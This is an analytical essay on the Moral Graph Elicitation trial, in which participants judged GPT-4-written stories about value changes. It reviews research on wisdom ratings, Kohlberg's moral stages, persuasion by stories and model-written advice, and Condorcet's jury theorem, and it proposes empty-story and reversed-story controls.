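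Participants imagined these people facing a difficult choice with no clear answer. They compared two people at a time, saying which one would be more likely to behave in each of 19 ways, such as thinking logically or caring about others' feelings. They then rated how wise each person was.

The 19 behaviours fell into two groups. Rudnev and colleagues call one "reflective orientation", which includes thinking before acting, controlling emotions and applying past experience. The other, "socio-emotional awareness", includes caring for others' feelings and recognising that one might be wrong. Much the same two groups appeared in all eight cultural regions they compared. Participants in different regions agreed almost perfectly about which of the ten people were reflective (an average correlation of 0.97, where 1 is complete agreement) and somewhat less about which were socially and emotionally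 aware (0.81).

Reflection counted for much more than caring. Wisdom ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with reflective orientation and 0.23 with socio-emotional awareness. Participants who thought someone reflective usually thought them caring too, with a correlation of 0.69. This overlap alone would give caring a correlation with wisdom of about 0.32 (0.47 × 0.69), even if caring contributed nothing by itself. The actual correlation is lower, which means that when two people seemed equally reflective, participants tended to find the more caring one slightly less wise. For instance, they rated the scientist wiser than the teacher, although they thought the two about equally reflective and the teacher more caring. Caring added a little to the ratings only among the most reflective people. In North America, the negative association between caring and wisdom was too small to distinguish from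 zero.

This agreement about types of people is impressive, but it could come from shared stereotypes. Nobody knew whether the scientist in the description was wise, so no answer could be shown to be wrong. Some of the answers do look like stereotypes. Participants rated the 75-year-old near the top on both dimensions, but research finds that wisdom does not reliably increase with age, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Wisdom*. They rated women very slightly less reflective than men. They also rated themselves more caring than most of the supposedly wise people on the list.

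Transition stories describe a change rather than an occupation, so stereotypes about scientists matter less. But the narrator of a transition story always looks back, draws a lesson and explains it calmly. If people take signs of reflection for wisdom, every narrator will seem wiser, whichever value they moved to.

### Ranking moral arguments

The closest precedent for the moral graph comes from research on moral development. The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg held that people's moral reasoning passes through a fixed series of stages. Children first think about punishment and reward, then about being good in the eyes of family and friends. Later, people consider the laws and needs of society as a whole, and some go on to consider rights and principles that laws ought to serve. A stage describes a person's reasons, not their conclusions. In Kohlberg's best-known dilemma, a man named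 Heinz can't afford a drug that would save his dying wife, and people at any stage may say that he should or shouldn't steal it.

The psychologist James Rest explained that a new stage of moral reasoning reorganises elements of the old stage together with new ones, rather than replacing the old stage or simply being added to it. This is close to what Klingefjord and colleagues mean by a value that balances an old value with others. If Kohlberg was right, people should be able to see that reasoning from later stages is better, and Rest, Elliot Turiel and Kohlberg tested this in 1969. They identified each child's stage and showed the child moral advice written at stages below and above it. The children tended to prefer the more advanced advice, though they found it harder to restate in their own words.

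Walker, de Vries and Bichard reviewed several later experiments of this kind in 1984 and found the same general pattern, in which people rejected reasoning below their own stage and preferred reasoning above it. They then ran a study in which participants compared statements in pairs, much as participants in the 2023 trial compared values. People again valued the higher-stage statements more.

*Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task* (Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden, 2001) used wording even closer to the moral graph's. In the study, 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian high-school students read three dilemmas, each with nine statements justifying the same course of action. The statements ranged from Kohlberg's stage 1 to stage 5, including intermediate steps. Participants sorted them from "simplistic" to "wise", whether or not they agreed with the action.

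On average, participants reproduced Kohlberg's order. For one group of Dutch students, the average correlation between a student's order and Kohlberg's was 0.59, so a student put very roughly seven pairs in ten in the same order as Kohlberg. For the Russian eighth-graders it was 0.34, or about six pairs in ten, not far above the five expected from guessing. Boom and colleagues also gave most participants a separate test of moral development, and those who scored higher agreed more with Kohlberg.

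| Participants' own stage | Number | Average age | Average correlation with Kohlberg's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 2 and 3 | 45 | 15.1 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 234 | 19.2 | 0.48 |
| Between 3 and 4 | 163 | 22.9 | 0.62 |

People made most of their mistakes when ordering statements from above their own stage, while they sorted those from below it quite consistently. The Russian eighth-graders ordered statements almost at random from the step between stages 2 and 3 upwards, and even the university students barely distinguished stage 4 from stage 5. Boom and Molenaar, in *A developmental model of hierarchical stage structure in objective moral judgements*, had earlier proposed a model in which people judge higher-stage statements without any clear order.

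If values work like stages, someone who has outgrown discipline can see that curiosity is wiser, and someone who still relies on discipline may see it too. But neither can help much in judging between two values that are both beyond them. The 2023 trial reduced this problem by showing people stories close to their own values. The problem remains for values near the top of the graph, which fewer participants will have reached and which a model would rely on most.

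Individual judgments were also very noisy. Of the 749 participants, only two gave the same order for all three dilemmas. Boom and colleagues conclude that only large numbers of participants would reveal the effect they were looking for. They had hundreds, whereas the average arrow in the 2023 trial had at most about fifteen.

There are reasons to doubt even the average result. In *Stage Structure in Objective Moral Judgment*, Hofmann, Miller and Epstein repeated an earlier study that had found support for the order of the stages in people's ratings. With 234 participants, including a more representative group of adults, they found no clear order. The psychologist Nicholas Emler and his colleagues have argued that the difference between stages 4 and 5 is really a difference between conservatives and liberals. Boom and colleagues admit that they can't completely rule this out.

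Kohlberg's order is also a problematic standard, because a student who disagrees with it is mistaken only if it is correct, and Boom and colleagues count students' agreement as evidence that it is. Critics have long suspected that Kohlberg's stages express one culture's ideals. If so, students from that culture would recognise them without having learned anything about morality. The moral graph is more vulnerable to this problem than Kohlberg's work was, because it has no theory that predicts which way its arrows should point.

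### Arguments that only sound wise

In the studies of moral stages that Walker and his co-authors reviewed, people could accurately paraphrase statements at most one stage above their own, yet they preferred higher-stage reasoning in general. So some of them must have preferred arguments they did not understand. They may have sensed a merit they couldn't put into words, or they may have been responding only to the longer sentences and grander words that advanced moral arguments tend to use.

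Researchers have tried to separate these explanations by controlling for language. Walker and colleagues still found the pattern after allowing for how difficult the statements were to read. Boom and colleagues made their statements roughly equal in length and checked that sentence complexity did not rise significantly with stage. These controls make it less likely that grand language explains the whole pattern, but they don't account for short, simple sentences that merely sound profound.

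Rest built a more direct check into his Defining Issues Test, a questionnaire designed to measure moral judgment. Participants read a dilemma and a list of considerations, rate how important each one is, and then rank the most important. Some considerations sound lofty but are meaningless, such as, in the Heinz dilemma, whether the essence of living is more encompassing than the termination of dying. Someone who ranks several of these highly is probably responding to how they sound, so Rest's scoring rules discard that person's whole questionnaire.

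The check identifies unreliable participants but does not measure how much style influences everyone else. A careful reader may reject obvious nonsense and still rate a good argument higher because it is well written. Still, the check limits the problem in a way that controls for sentence length cannot, and participants do not need to know about it.

### How people rate moral advice from language models

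Style is a greater concern in the 2023 trial than in Kohlberg's work, because GPT-4 wrote all the stories. Studies of moral advice from language models give some idea of how readers respond to model-written prose.

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni and colleagues showed American adults pairs of answers to moral questions, one by an undergraduate and one by GPT-4, without saying who wrote them. Participants rated the GPT-4 answers as more virtuous, trustworthy and intelligent. When asked to identify the computer's answer, they were right about 80% of the time, mainly because of word choice and length (Dolan, *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds*, 2024). Because the answers differed noticeably in style, the ratings can't show which had better moral reasoning. A published reply, *Stylistic Language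 Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes GPT-4's higher ratings to the language of its answers.

Undergraduates are also a weak standard of comparison. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared a later model, GPT-4o, with Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who writes an ethics advice column for the New York Times. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found the model's advice more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

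Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, tried to make the comparison fairer. They gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, then asked ordinary people recruited online, business students, and a panel of academics and clergy with expertise in ethics to choose the more useful of two unlabelled replies. The ordinary people chose GPT-4's reply 59.6% of the time, the business students 51.3% and the experts 55.5%.

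This is one of the few direct comparisons between lay and expert judges, but it included only eleven experts. The two groups appear to agree, but the experts' result is consistent with choosing the model anywhere from about a third to about three-quarters of the time, so they may have shared the public's taste or clearly preferred Appiah. Meincke and colleagues also say that their participants judged the substance of the advice together with how well it was written.

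One set of experiments suggests that polished writing does not directly make people more likely to agree with a moral justification. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, collected justifications for moral choices from people and from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. New participants guessed who had written each one and said whether they agreed with it. Length, typing errors and words such as "I" influenced their guesses but were not independently associated with agreement. Participants agreed less often with a justification if they believed a machine had written it, whoever the real author was.

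This matters for the astronomer's story, which is a first-person report of something that never happened. A participant who believes the narrator is real may give her credit for experience, and one who suspects that a machine wrote the story may give her too little credit. The institute could measure this effect by truthfully telling half of the readers that a language model wrote the story and telling the other half nothing about its author.

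These ratings don't show that the advice was good. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) points out that a system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller. Similarly, a model that learned to write what people call wise would learn their errors about wisdom.

### An empty transition story

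Rest's meaningless items have an obvious equivalent for the moral graph, which is a transition story with the usual form and no content. Here is an invented one:

"I used to rely on discipline and routine. Then, walking by the sea one evening, I realized that achievement is only the outward form of a deeper growth. Now I let that growth guide me, and I have never felt more whole."

Nobody could tell from this story what the narrator will do differently, even though she endorses the change, no longer needs the old value and seems to say what was wrong with it. The matching values card would be just as vague, with items like "moments when potential unfolds into itself". A participant who compares the cards carefully should answer "not sure".

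Researchers could show such stories to some participants and the real story to others, in both its original form and a flat, clumsy rewrite. Suppose the results were these:

| Story | Share answering "became wiser" |
|---|---|
| Discipline to curiosity, as GPT-4 wrote it | 73% |
| Discipline to curiosity, rewritten clumsily | 65% |
| Empty story, well written | 55% |

Good writing would then add only eight points to the real story, but the empty story would also win a majority, so a majority would be far too low a threshold for an edge. The organisers should instead measure how far a real story beats an empty one. They would need about 110 readers per story for an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 73% and 55%. That is too many for every edge, but they could reuse the same few empty stories across the whole graph. If each of the 500 participants read one, the organisers would know quite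 precisely how many votes a story can win by its form alone, and could raise the threshold accordingly.

They could also follow Rest and discard participants who fall for the empty stories. Suppose 150 of the 500 are swayed by style and always answer "became wiser", while the other 350 read carefully but charitably give that answer one time in five. With one empty story, discarding everyone who falls for it would remove all 150 and also 70 careful readers. With two, discarding only those who fall for both would remove the 150 and just 14 careful readers, if each participant's two answers are independent. Real participants would be less consistent, and if the 150 fell for each story only four times in five, the two-story rule would remove only 96 of them.

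Discarding people is a bigger problem here than it was for Rest, because the institute wanted a sample that represented the country. Boom and colleagues note that scores on tests of moral reasoning correlate moderately with verbal intelligence, typically at 0.3 to 0.4. The ability to spot empty language might have a similar correlation, and filtering on it would then remove less educated participants from a process that is supposed to include them. It seems better to keep everyone and use the empty stories to set the threshold and to improve the writing of the real ones.

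An empty story also tests only whether participants notice empty language. A new value can be clear and still be worse than the old one, as with the lawyer who lost her faith in justice and now asks only who has leverage. To learn whether participants can recognise a change for the worse, researchers would have to write her story as warmly as the astronomer's, leave out the ten years of lost cases, as she might herself, and see how many people call her wiser.

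## How values are learned from experience, and what a story conveys

An arrow in a moral graph should record that people who move from one value to the other learn something. In most psychological and philosophical accounts of such learning, a person acts, sees the result and adjusts, usually many times. Participants in the 2023 trial instead read a story of about a hundred words. They may well have learned from it, but probably not the same thing as someone who had lived through the change.

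### What an action is worth

You might tell George the truth because lying is wrong, or because you expect deceiving him to end badly. The psychologist Fiery Cushman (2013) uses this example to separate two ways of valuing actions. In the first, people value an action directly, based on how such actions have turned out before. In the second, they use a mental model to predict what the action would cause, and value it accordingly. Researchers who study learning from rewards call these "model-free" and "model-based" learning. Klingefjord and colleagues find most notions of value in moral psychology vague, and mention Cushman's work as one of the few exceptions.

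In the simplest kind of model-free learning, the learner moves an estimate part of the way towards each new result:

new value = old value + learning rate × (result − old value)

Suppose a father starts a nightly homework hour. He counts a calm evening as 1 and a quarrel as −1, starts with a value of 0 for the homework hour, and has a learning rate of 0.2. After five calm evenings, the value is 0.67. Then his son changes schools, the work becomes too hard, and every evening ends in a quarrel. The value falls to 0.34, then 0.07, then −0.14, so it takes three quarrels to become negative. A father who reasoned from a model, and knew that the work had become too hard, could have changed his approach on the first evening.

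But both fathers assume that they want calm evenings. If a father lets his son play on the computer all night, the evenings will be calm, and this policy will also reach 0.67 in five days. He will have accurately learned how to get calm evenings. To learn that calm was the wrong thing to want, he needs another kind of experience, such as his son telling him years later, "I stopped asking for help because nobody seemed to mind." He would then be learning what an outcome is worth, not only which action produces it.

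Moral Graph Elicitation doesn't separate learning a better way to reach a goal from learning that the goal matters less. If discipline and curiosity are both ways to reach a sense of achievement, the narrator has mostly learned which one works better, and a parent could check this by trying both. No similar trial would show a parent that achievement matters less than he had thought.

People may also rely more on habit when learning about other people's welfare than about their own. Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues, in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, found that people relied more on model-free learning to avoid harming someone else than to avoid harm to themselves. If this holds outside the laboratory, people's sense of what hurts others may be slow to adjust when circumstances change, as the father's was.

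### When someone else arranges the consequences

People can learn the value of a general approach to making decisions, as well as the value of a single action. In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2026) gave 2,328 people in four experiments a series of realistic dilemmas. In each dilemma, a moral rule prescribed one choice and a comparison of costs and benefits favoured the other. Participants made 13 choices and saw the consequences of each before making the next. For some participants the cost-benefit choices consistently turned out well, and for others the rule-following choices did. Participants came to rely more on whichever approach had worked.

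In an earlier version of the research, *Learning from Consequences Shapes Reliance on Moral Rules vs. Cost-Benefit Reasoning*, Maier, Cheung and colleagues (2023) reported that the effect extended beyond the task, with participants' answers to a general questionnaire about utilitarian attitudes shifting in the same direction. They took this as a sign of moral learning, and not just of people getting better at the experiment.

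It does seem to be learning, since the participants changed their minds in response to evidence. But the experimenters had decided in advance which approach would succeed in each group. Someone from one group could sincerely say that she used to follow rules and now saw that outcomes are what matter, and someone from the other could sincerely describe the opposite change. If other people voted on both accounts, the moral graph could get arrows in both directions. Each person learned something true about the dilemmas she had faced, but would be wrong to assume that the rest of life is like them.

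People can learn moral rules from feedback that involves no consequences. *Moral decision making on the fly* describes two experiments in which participants learned new moral rules because the experimenters corrected their decisions. The paper presents this flexibility as useful, and it often is, since a newcomer to a hospital or a foreign country has to pick up rules quickly. But people who learn this way learn what the person correcting them approves of, so a child in a family of thieves could learn bad rules equally well.

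Whether learning improves someone's judgment depends on what the feedback measures. A hotel manager who earns a bonus when complaints fall may learn to run a better hotel or to hide the complaint forms. Recorded complaints would fall either way, but her guests could tell the difference, which supports Kitcher's demand that the people a change affects be heard.

Since their 2026 study, Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues have asked what people store when they learn like this. *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning* adapts a laboratory method called the two-step task to a dilemma between cost-benefit reasoning and rules such as obeying authority. In the usual version of the task, each first choice normally leads to its own second stage but occasionally leads to the other one. If one of these unusual transitions leads to a reward, a model-free learner will repeat her first choice,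 because a reward followed it. A model-based learner will switch, because the other first choice leads to the rewarding stage more often. Someone who has come to trust a moral rule through model-free learning has a feeling about the rule but no account of why it works, so we shouldn't expect her to explain very well why she came to trust it.

### Intuitions and other people's examples

The philosopher Peter Railton sees less reason to worry about people who can't explain themselves. He thinks moral intuitions come from a system of feeling that learns from experience, and that they can respond to good reasons a person can't state. An experienced midwife may sense that something is wrong before she can say what it is, and other staff are right to take her seriously. Railton thinks moral intuition can become skilled in a similar way.

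The best case for trusting participants' quick answers is that someone who has watched relatives and colleagues change for forty years may sense, without being able to say why, that the astronomer's change is a good one. But the midwife's intuition is good because she soon finds out whether she was right. A mother of three has had hundreds of homework evenings to learn from, but much less feedback on whether adults who discover a hobby are better off five years later. Her sense that the astronomer became wiser may be as reliable as the midwife's intuition, or it may only reflect her familiarity with how such stories end.

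People also learn values by working out what others value. In 2017, Max Kleiman-Weiner, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed a mathematical model in which a learner infers from people's behaviour how much weight they give to the welfare of different individuals. Suppose a boy thinks there is a 20% chance that his grandmother puts guests before family. He thinks she would give a guest the last slice of cake 90% of the time if she puts guests first, and 30% of the time otherwise. If she gives a guest the last slice, his estimate should rise to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.24), or 43%, by Bayes' rule. If she does it again, it should rise to 69%.

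At that point he knows something about his grandmother, but he hasn't yet adopted her value. In the model, learners also adjust their own values towards those of people they care about, and try to make their principles fit their feelings towards particular people. Readers of a transition story can easily learn what the narrator values, because she tells them, but they have no relationship with her that would give them a reason to do the rest.

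### How long a moral judgment lasts

If a person has learned something, we expect the change to last at least a week. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people the same six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. For each dilemma, participants rated on a seven-point scale whether a character should sacrifice one person to save five. The researchers changed the characters' names the second time so that fewer people would remember the scenarios.

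The two sets of ratings had an average correlation of 0.66. Participants changed 49% of their ratings, and 14% crossed the midpoint, switching from "do it" to "don't" or the reverse. Just over half the participants made such a switch on at least one of the six dilemmas. These dilemmas are unusually hard, but the correlation was similar to those for other measures of moral judgment, which mostly fall between 0.4 and 0.8.

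In a third round with 241 of the participants, those who had reversed a judgment earlier were more likely to reverse it again. People who had changed their minds for a good reason would be expected to keep the new judgment. Only 16% said they had changed their minds about a dilemma after thinking about or discussing it, and they accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong conclude that most of the changes were probably not responses to reasons. They allow that some may be measurement error, because people may answer a survey less carefully than they would judge a real case.

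This matters for edges with few votes. Suppose each voter on a transition story had a 14% chance of switching between "wiser" and another answer a week later. An edge with eleven "wiser" votes out of fifteen would lose its majority less than 4% of the time, but an edge with eight out of fifteen would lose it 39% of the time. Nobody knows whether 14% is right for transition stories. The organisers could find out cheaply by inviting the same participants back after a week, which would also show whether a story had a lasting effect on them.

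### What a reader can learn from a story

Some experiences may be impossible to judge without having had them. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul describes experiences that teach people something they couldn't learn in any other way and change what they care about. Her best-known example is a person who has the chance to become a vampire. The person's friends who have become vampires all recommend it, but they now have vampires' tastes, and the person can't imagine a vampire's life well enough to compare it with a human one. Paul thinks deciding whether to have a first child is much the same.

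If she is right, onlookers can judge some arrows better than others. Nearly everyone has been bored by a routine and absorbed by a hobby, so the astronomer's change is easy to imagine. Deciding about a pregnancy is harder to imagine, yet participants who had never faced that decision had to judge "Informed Autonomy" from a card and a story.

Other philosophers, including Elizabeth Harman, have replied that we can rely on testimony. A woman who has never had a child can learn from her sister, and from friends whose judgment she trusts, that people like her are usually glad they had children. She won't know what having a child is like, but she may know enough to decide well. This seems right, and ordinary life depends on such testimony. Most people, for example, know that heroin addiction is bad without having experienced it.

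But the story isn't testimony, because the astronomer doesn't exist. GPT-4 may have learned from many sincere accounts of people changing their lives, but we can't assume its story passes on what they reported, because the institute prompted it to describe a gain for whichever pair of values it received. It would have produced much the same story even if most real people who gave up discipline for curiosity had regretted it.

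A story can still work as an argument by pointing out something that readers can check against their own memories. Klingefjord and colleagues probably mean this when they compare the stories to deliberation, in which people learn from one another before they vote. They report that 70.3% of participants agreed they had learned something about other people's values. The values on the cards came from other participants, but the reasons for moving from one value to another came from GPT-4, and participants could not ask it questions as they could ask a neighbour at a public meeting.

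The 113-word astronomy story gives a reader little to check. The narrator's eyes light up, which is also what the "Igniting Curiosity" card tells a reader to look for, so the story confirms the card partly by repeating it. She researches astronomy for hours, then concludes that curiosity can lead to growth and achievement, but she doesn't mention anything she achieved. Maier and his co-authors showed each participant the results of 13 decisions, while the astronomy story shows one change with one result that the writer chose in advance.

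### Stories as persuasion

People often absorb beliefs from a story without treating it as an argument. In experiments published in 2000, the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock found that readers who were more absorbed in a story held beliefs closer to those it implied and noticed fewer parts that seemed false. Telling readers that the story was fiction made little difference. A reader who is imagining how it felt to stay up late reading about stars is not also asking how many people regretted giving up their routines.

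Language models have become much better at persuasion since the trial. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Those systems were far more capable than GPT-4, and raising money is a different task from writing one short story for everyone, so we can infer little about the 2023 votes from the size of the effect. But repeating the trial with a current model would probably produce more convincing stories for every pair, including pairs where neither value is wiser.

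Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge the risk and say more work is needed on how far a convincing story can sway participants. Yet in the same paper they say the stories show that people can assess the quality of claimed gains in wisdom. The trial included no stories meant to show a loss of wisdom, so participants would have answered "wiser" most of the time whether they could tell good changes from bad or believed any convincing story.

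### Telling the story the other way round

The decisive control is an equally good story about the reverse move. The pianist went from curiosity to discipline, and here is an invented story of another such change, in the form that participants read:

"I used to believe curiosity was all I needed. I followed every new interest and waited to feel inspired, but my flat filled up with unfinished projects. Then a friend asked me to spend Saturday mornings helping her restore an old boat. Some weeks I didn't want to go, but I went, and in May we put it in the water. I had never finished anything that big. I still get curious, but now I choose one thing and stick with it."

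This story took no special skill to write, and its narrator, unlike the astronomer, has a boat as a result of her change. Researchers could randomly assign each participant to read only one of the two stories, then compare the shares who answer "became wiser". Half the difference between the shares is a rough measure of how much the direction of the change matters. Their average shows how readily people approve of a change when someone tells it well.

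| Possible result | Discipline to curiosity | Curiosity to discipline | Effect of direction | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers judge the values | 73% | 27% | 23 points | 50% |
| Readers judge both | 73% | 55% | 9 points | 64% |
| Readers judge the telling | 73% | 70% | 1.5 points | 71.5% |

All three rows look the same in a trial that includes only the first story. Under a simple majority rule, the second and third rows would produce arrows in both directions.

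This need not take much effort. Assuming independent votes, if half of the judgments in 2023 had been about reversed stories, the organisers would have known the average difference between the two directions to within about five percentage points. That would show how far to trust the graph as a whole, though not whether any single edge is right.

Making the two stories equally good is difficult. GPT-4 may write better about curiosity than about discipline because people have written more warmly about it, in which case a difference in votes would partly reflect the model's bias. It would help if people who believe in discipline wrote or edited the reverse story, and if separate readers judged which story is better written. If several able writers tried and failed to make the reverse move sound like a gain, that would support Taylor's premise that no equally plausible story runs the other way,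 and so would be good evidence for the arrow.

The institute's published accounts don't report this control. The nearest thing is in *OpenAI x DFT*, which describes the two edges that the institute dropped because of their direction as "bidirectional". This could mean that enough voters thought one story showed a loss of wisdom, or that GPT-4 had written stories in both directions for the same pair. The second seems less common by design, because under the plan in *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, the system picked out the values that might be more comprehensive before asking anyone about them. People could vote against the proposed direction but did not choose it.

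The institute released an export of the moral graph with the project's code, so researchers could look for pairs of values that have stories in both directions. Such pairs would be worth examining, but they would be a weak control because nobody matched the stories for quality or assigned voters to them at random. Two or three pairs with about fifteen votes each would also be too few to show whether participants were judging the values or the writing.

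*OpenAI x DFT* does state the principle that the control would test. It says that people could check a highly capable future AI's reasoning for the new values it proposes only if the AI were unable to write reasoning that "sounds good" for arbitrary transitions. The same requirement applies to GPT-4 and the discipline story, and the institute could have tested it with the 500 people it had already recruited.

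## When a majority's judgment is evidence: Condorcet's jury theorem

If participants responded only to how well GPT-4 told a story, no number of votes would make their answers evidence about values. But if they respond to the values and sometimes misjudge them, a majority vote can cancel some of their mistakes. In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet calculated how many. Political philosophers still argue about whether his result is a reason to trust democracies.

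### The theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem is about a group that chooses between two answers by majority vote. It has four premises:

1. One of the answers is correct.
2. Each judge is more likely than not to pick the correct answer. The probability that she does is her competence, and in the simplest version every judge has the same competence.
3. The judges err independently, so learning that one of them was wrong doesn't make it more likely that another was.
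4. Each judge votes for the answer she believes is correct.

If all four conditions hold, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows. (Groups here have an odd number of members, to avoid ties.) This happens for the same reason that a coin weighted slightly towards heads may come up tails twice in a row but will nearly always show more heads than tails over a thousand tosses.

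For 15 judges with competence p, the chance that exactly k are right is C(15, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁵⁻ᵏ, where C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of 15. A majority is eight or more, so the chance that a majority is right is the sum for k from 8 to 15, which is 0.79 if p is 0.6 and 0.21 if p is 0.4.

| Competence of each judge | 15 judges | 101 judges |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5% | under 0.1% |
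| 0.4 | 21% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 79% | 98% |
| 0.7 | 95% | over 99.9% |

The top rows show a problem that Goodin and Estlund (2004) point out in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*. If judges are wrong more often than right, adding more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

The majority's accuracy in the bottom rows is suspiciously high. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) calculate that if 100,000 voters are each right 51% of the time, the majority will be wrong in about one in eight billion votes. No electorate is that reliable, so they conclude that something must be wrong with the theorem's premises.

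The premise that jurors vote sincerely is probably the least troublesome here. Game theorists worry about a juror who reasons that her vote matters only if her colleagues are evenly split, infers that half of these competent people disagree with her, and votes against her own opinion. People who judge three short stories in an online survey are unlikely to reason this way. They are more likely to click an answer in a hurry, which only dilutes the other votes, or to vote against a story about abortion because they don't want its value to win.

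### Is there a fact to be right about?

Estlund points out in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that some people doubt political questions have correct answers at all. The same doubt naturally arises about whether curiosity is wiser than discipline. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) raises this doubt as an objection to using the theorem to defend democratic control of AI values, because that defense would have to assume an objective fact about what AI systems ought to value.

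According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the theorem only needs a fact that doesn't depend on the vote or on who takes part in it. Moral realists believe in such facts, and constructivists can too, as long as whatever makes an answer correct is in place before anyone votes. For discipline and curiosity, the fact might be whether parents like these would still endorse the move after trying both approaches for a year and hearing what their children thought. Fifteen readers could be right or wrong about that, and researchers with enough money could check.

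Defining "wiser" as whatever most participants call wiser would not work, because the majority would then be correct by definition, and its vote would be evidence only of how participants voted.

A relativist may hold that the correct answer differs from person to person. In versions of the theorem for this case, each person votes for what is right by her own standard, and the majority tends to find the answer that is right for most of them. An arrow would then mean that the move is a gain for most people like the voters. But if the move would help nine of the fifteen voters slightly and lead the other six to give up on anything difficult, the arrow would be bad advice for a user like the six, even though the majority was right by this standard.

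A more ordinary problem is that voters may be answering different questions. In the Encyclopedia's example of a presidential election, one voter asks who would best serve the public good and another asks who would best satisfy citizens' preferences. Participants who read the astronomer's story might ask whether she learned something, whether she is happier, or whether a ten-year-old should get similar advice. If the fifteen readers are answering different questions, no single answer is correct for all of them, and it isn't clear what they would need to be competent at.

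### Doing worse than a coin

Ignorance alone shouldn't push anyone's competence below one half, because a person who knows nothing would guess right about half the time. Goodin and Estlund suggest that competence could fall below one half if voters all rely on the same misleading sources. In his own work, Estlund rejects the competence premise and calls the theorem "too shaky a basis" for defending democracy.

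Slavery is the obvious example. Suppose fifteen free men in a slave-trading port in 1780 heard a story about a young merchant who felt uneasy about the trade. He spent a season on a plantation, saw well-fed people and an orderly household, and concluded that he had really only wanted masters to be kind. Most of the fifteen would probably say that he had become wiser. Their clergy, laws and newspapers had taught them to think so, and many of them made money from the trade, so their judgment would be biased rather than random. If each had a competence of 0.3, a majority would be right 5% of the time, and polling the whole town would make a wrong majority even more likely.

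Changing who votes would help much more. Suppose 60 free men with a competence of 0.3 vote alongside 40 enslaved people with a competence of 0.95. The average competence is now 0.56, and if they judge independently, the majority is right about 93% of the time. This supports Kitcher's view that moral inquiry should include the people a change affects, without relying on fairness. In the homework case, it suggests giving more votes to people who wouldn't do their homework as children.

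It is hard to tell from the votes alone which kind of group has voted. Goodin and Estlund point out that if a large electorate splits 60 to 40, and the theorem's other premises hold, the average voter must be right either about 60% or about 40% of the time. A vote of eleven to four similarly suggests a competence of roughly 0.73 or 0.27, though fifteen votes are too few for a precise estimate. The higher figure is the more charitable assumption, and it seems reasonable for everyday questions. But we think the lower figure is about right for the port, because of what we know about slavery independently of the vote.

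*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment* notes that the jury theorem can also be used to argue for rule by experts. A majority of fifteen experts with a competence of 0.7 would be right 95% of the time, though a majority of about 65 ordinary people with a competence of 0.6 would do equally well. If we knew everyone's competence, the best rule would weight their votes by it. Someone who is right 80% of the time would count 3.4 times as much as someone who is right 60% of the time, and someone who is usually wrong would count negatively. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) argues that without good weights, the theorem's conditions are unlikely to hold. But there is no agreed way to measure competence about values. Estlund grants that some people judge better than others but still opposes giving them more power, because nobody can identify them beyond reasonable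 doubt.

### One story, fifteen readers

Judges who don't talk to one another may still not be independent, though people often assume they are. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a government that asks a group of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, without letting them communicate. If the published accounts make the banks look healthier than they are, most of the economists will make the same mistake. They may also share a mistaken theory, or the weather may give many of them headaches that impair their judgment.

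The participants who vote on an edge judge it separately, but they all read the same two cards and the same story. If GPT-4 left out what the narrator lost by giving up discipline, every reader is missing the same fact.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of stories are sound and each of their readers has a competence of 0.7. The other 20% mislead, and each of their readers has a competence of 0.3. Average competence is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, which seems high enough for the theorem to apply. The table compares these readers with judges who also have a competence of 0.62 but err independently.

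| Number of judges | Independent errors | Everyone reads the same story |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 15 | 83% | 77% |
| 101 | 99% | 80% |
| Very many | 100% | 80% |

A very large crowd is almost certainly right when the story is sound and almost certainly wrong when the story misleads. The crowd is therefore right as often as stories are sound, and adding voters can't improve on that.

Dietrich and Spiekermann's repaired theorem generalises this. It requires the judges to be independent only once we hold fixed everything that influences them all, such as the story. Their competence can fall below one half in some cases, because some stories (or economic data) mislead nearly everyone, but a competence of 0.7 must be at least as common as 0.3, 0.6 at least as common as 0.4, and so on. Under these premises, larger groups still do better than smaller ones, but even an enormous group can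 be wrong. As a group grows, its chance of being right approaches the share of cases in which the shared evidence points the right way, plus half the share in which it points neither way.

If any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of n judges who are right varies as much as it would among n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. In the example, ρ is about 0.11, so by this measure the fifteen readers are equivalent to about six independent judges, and an unlimited number of readers would be equivalent to only about nine.

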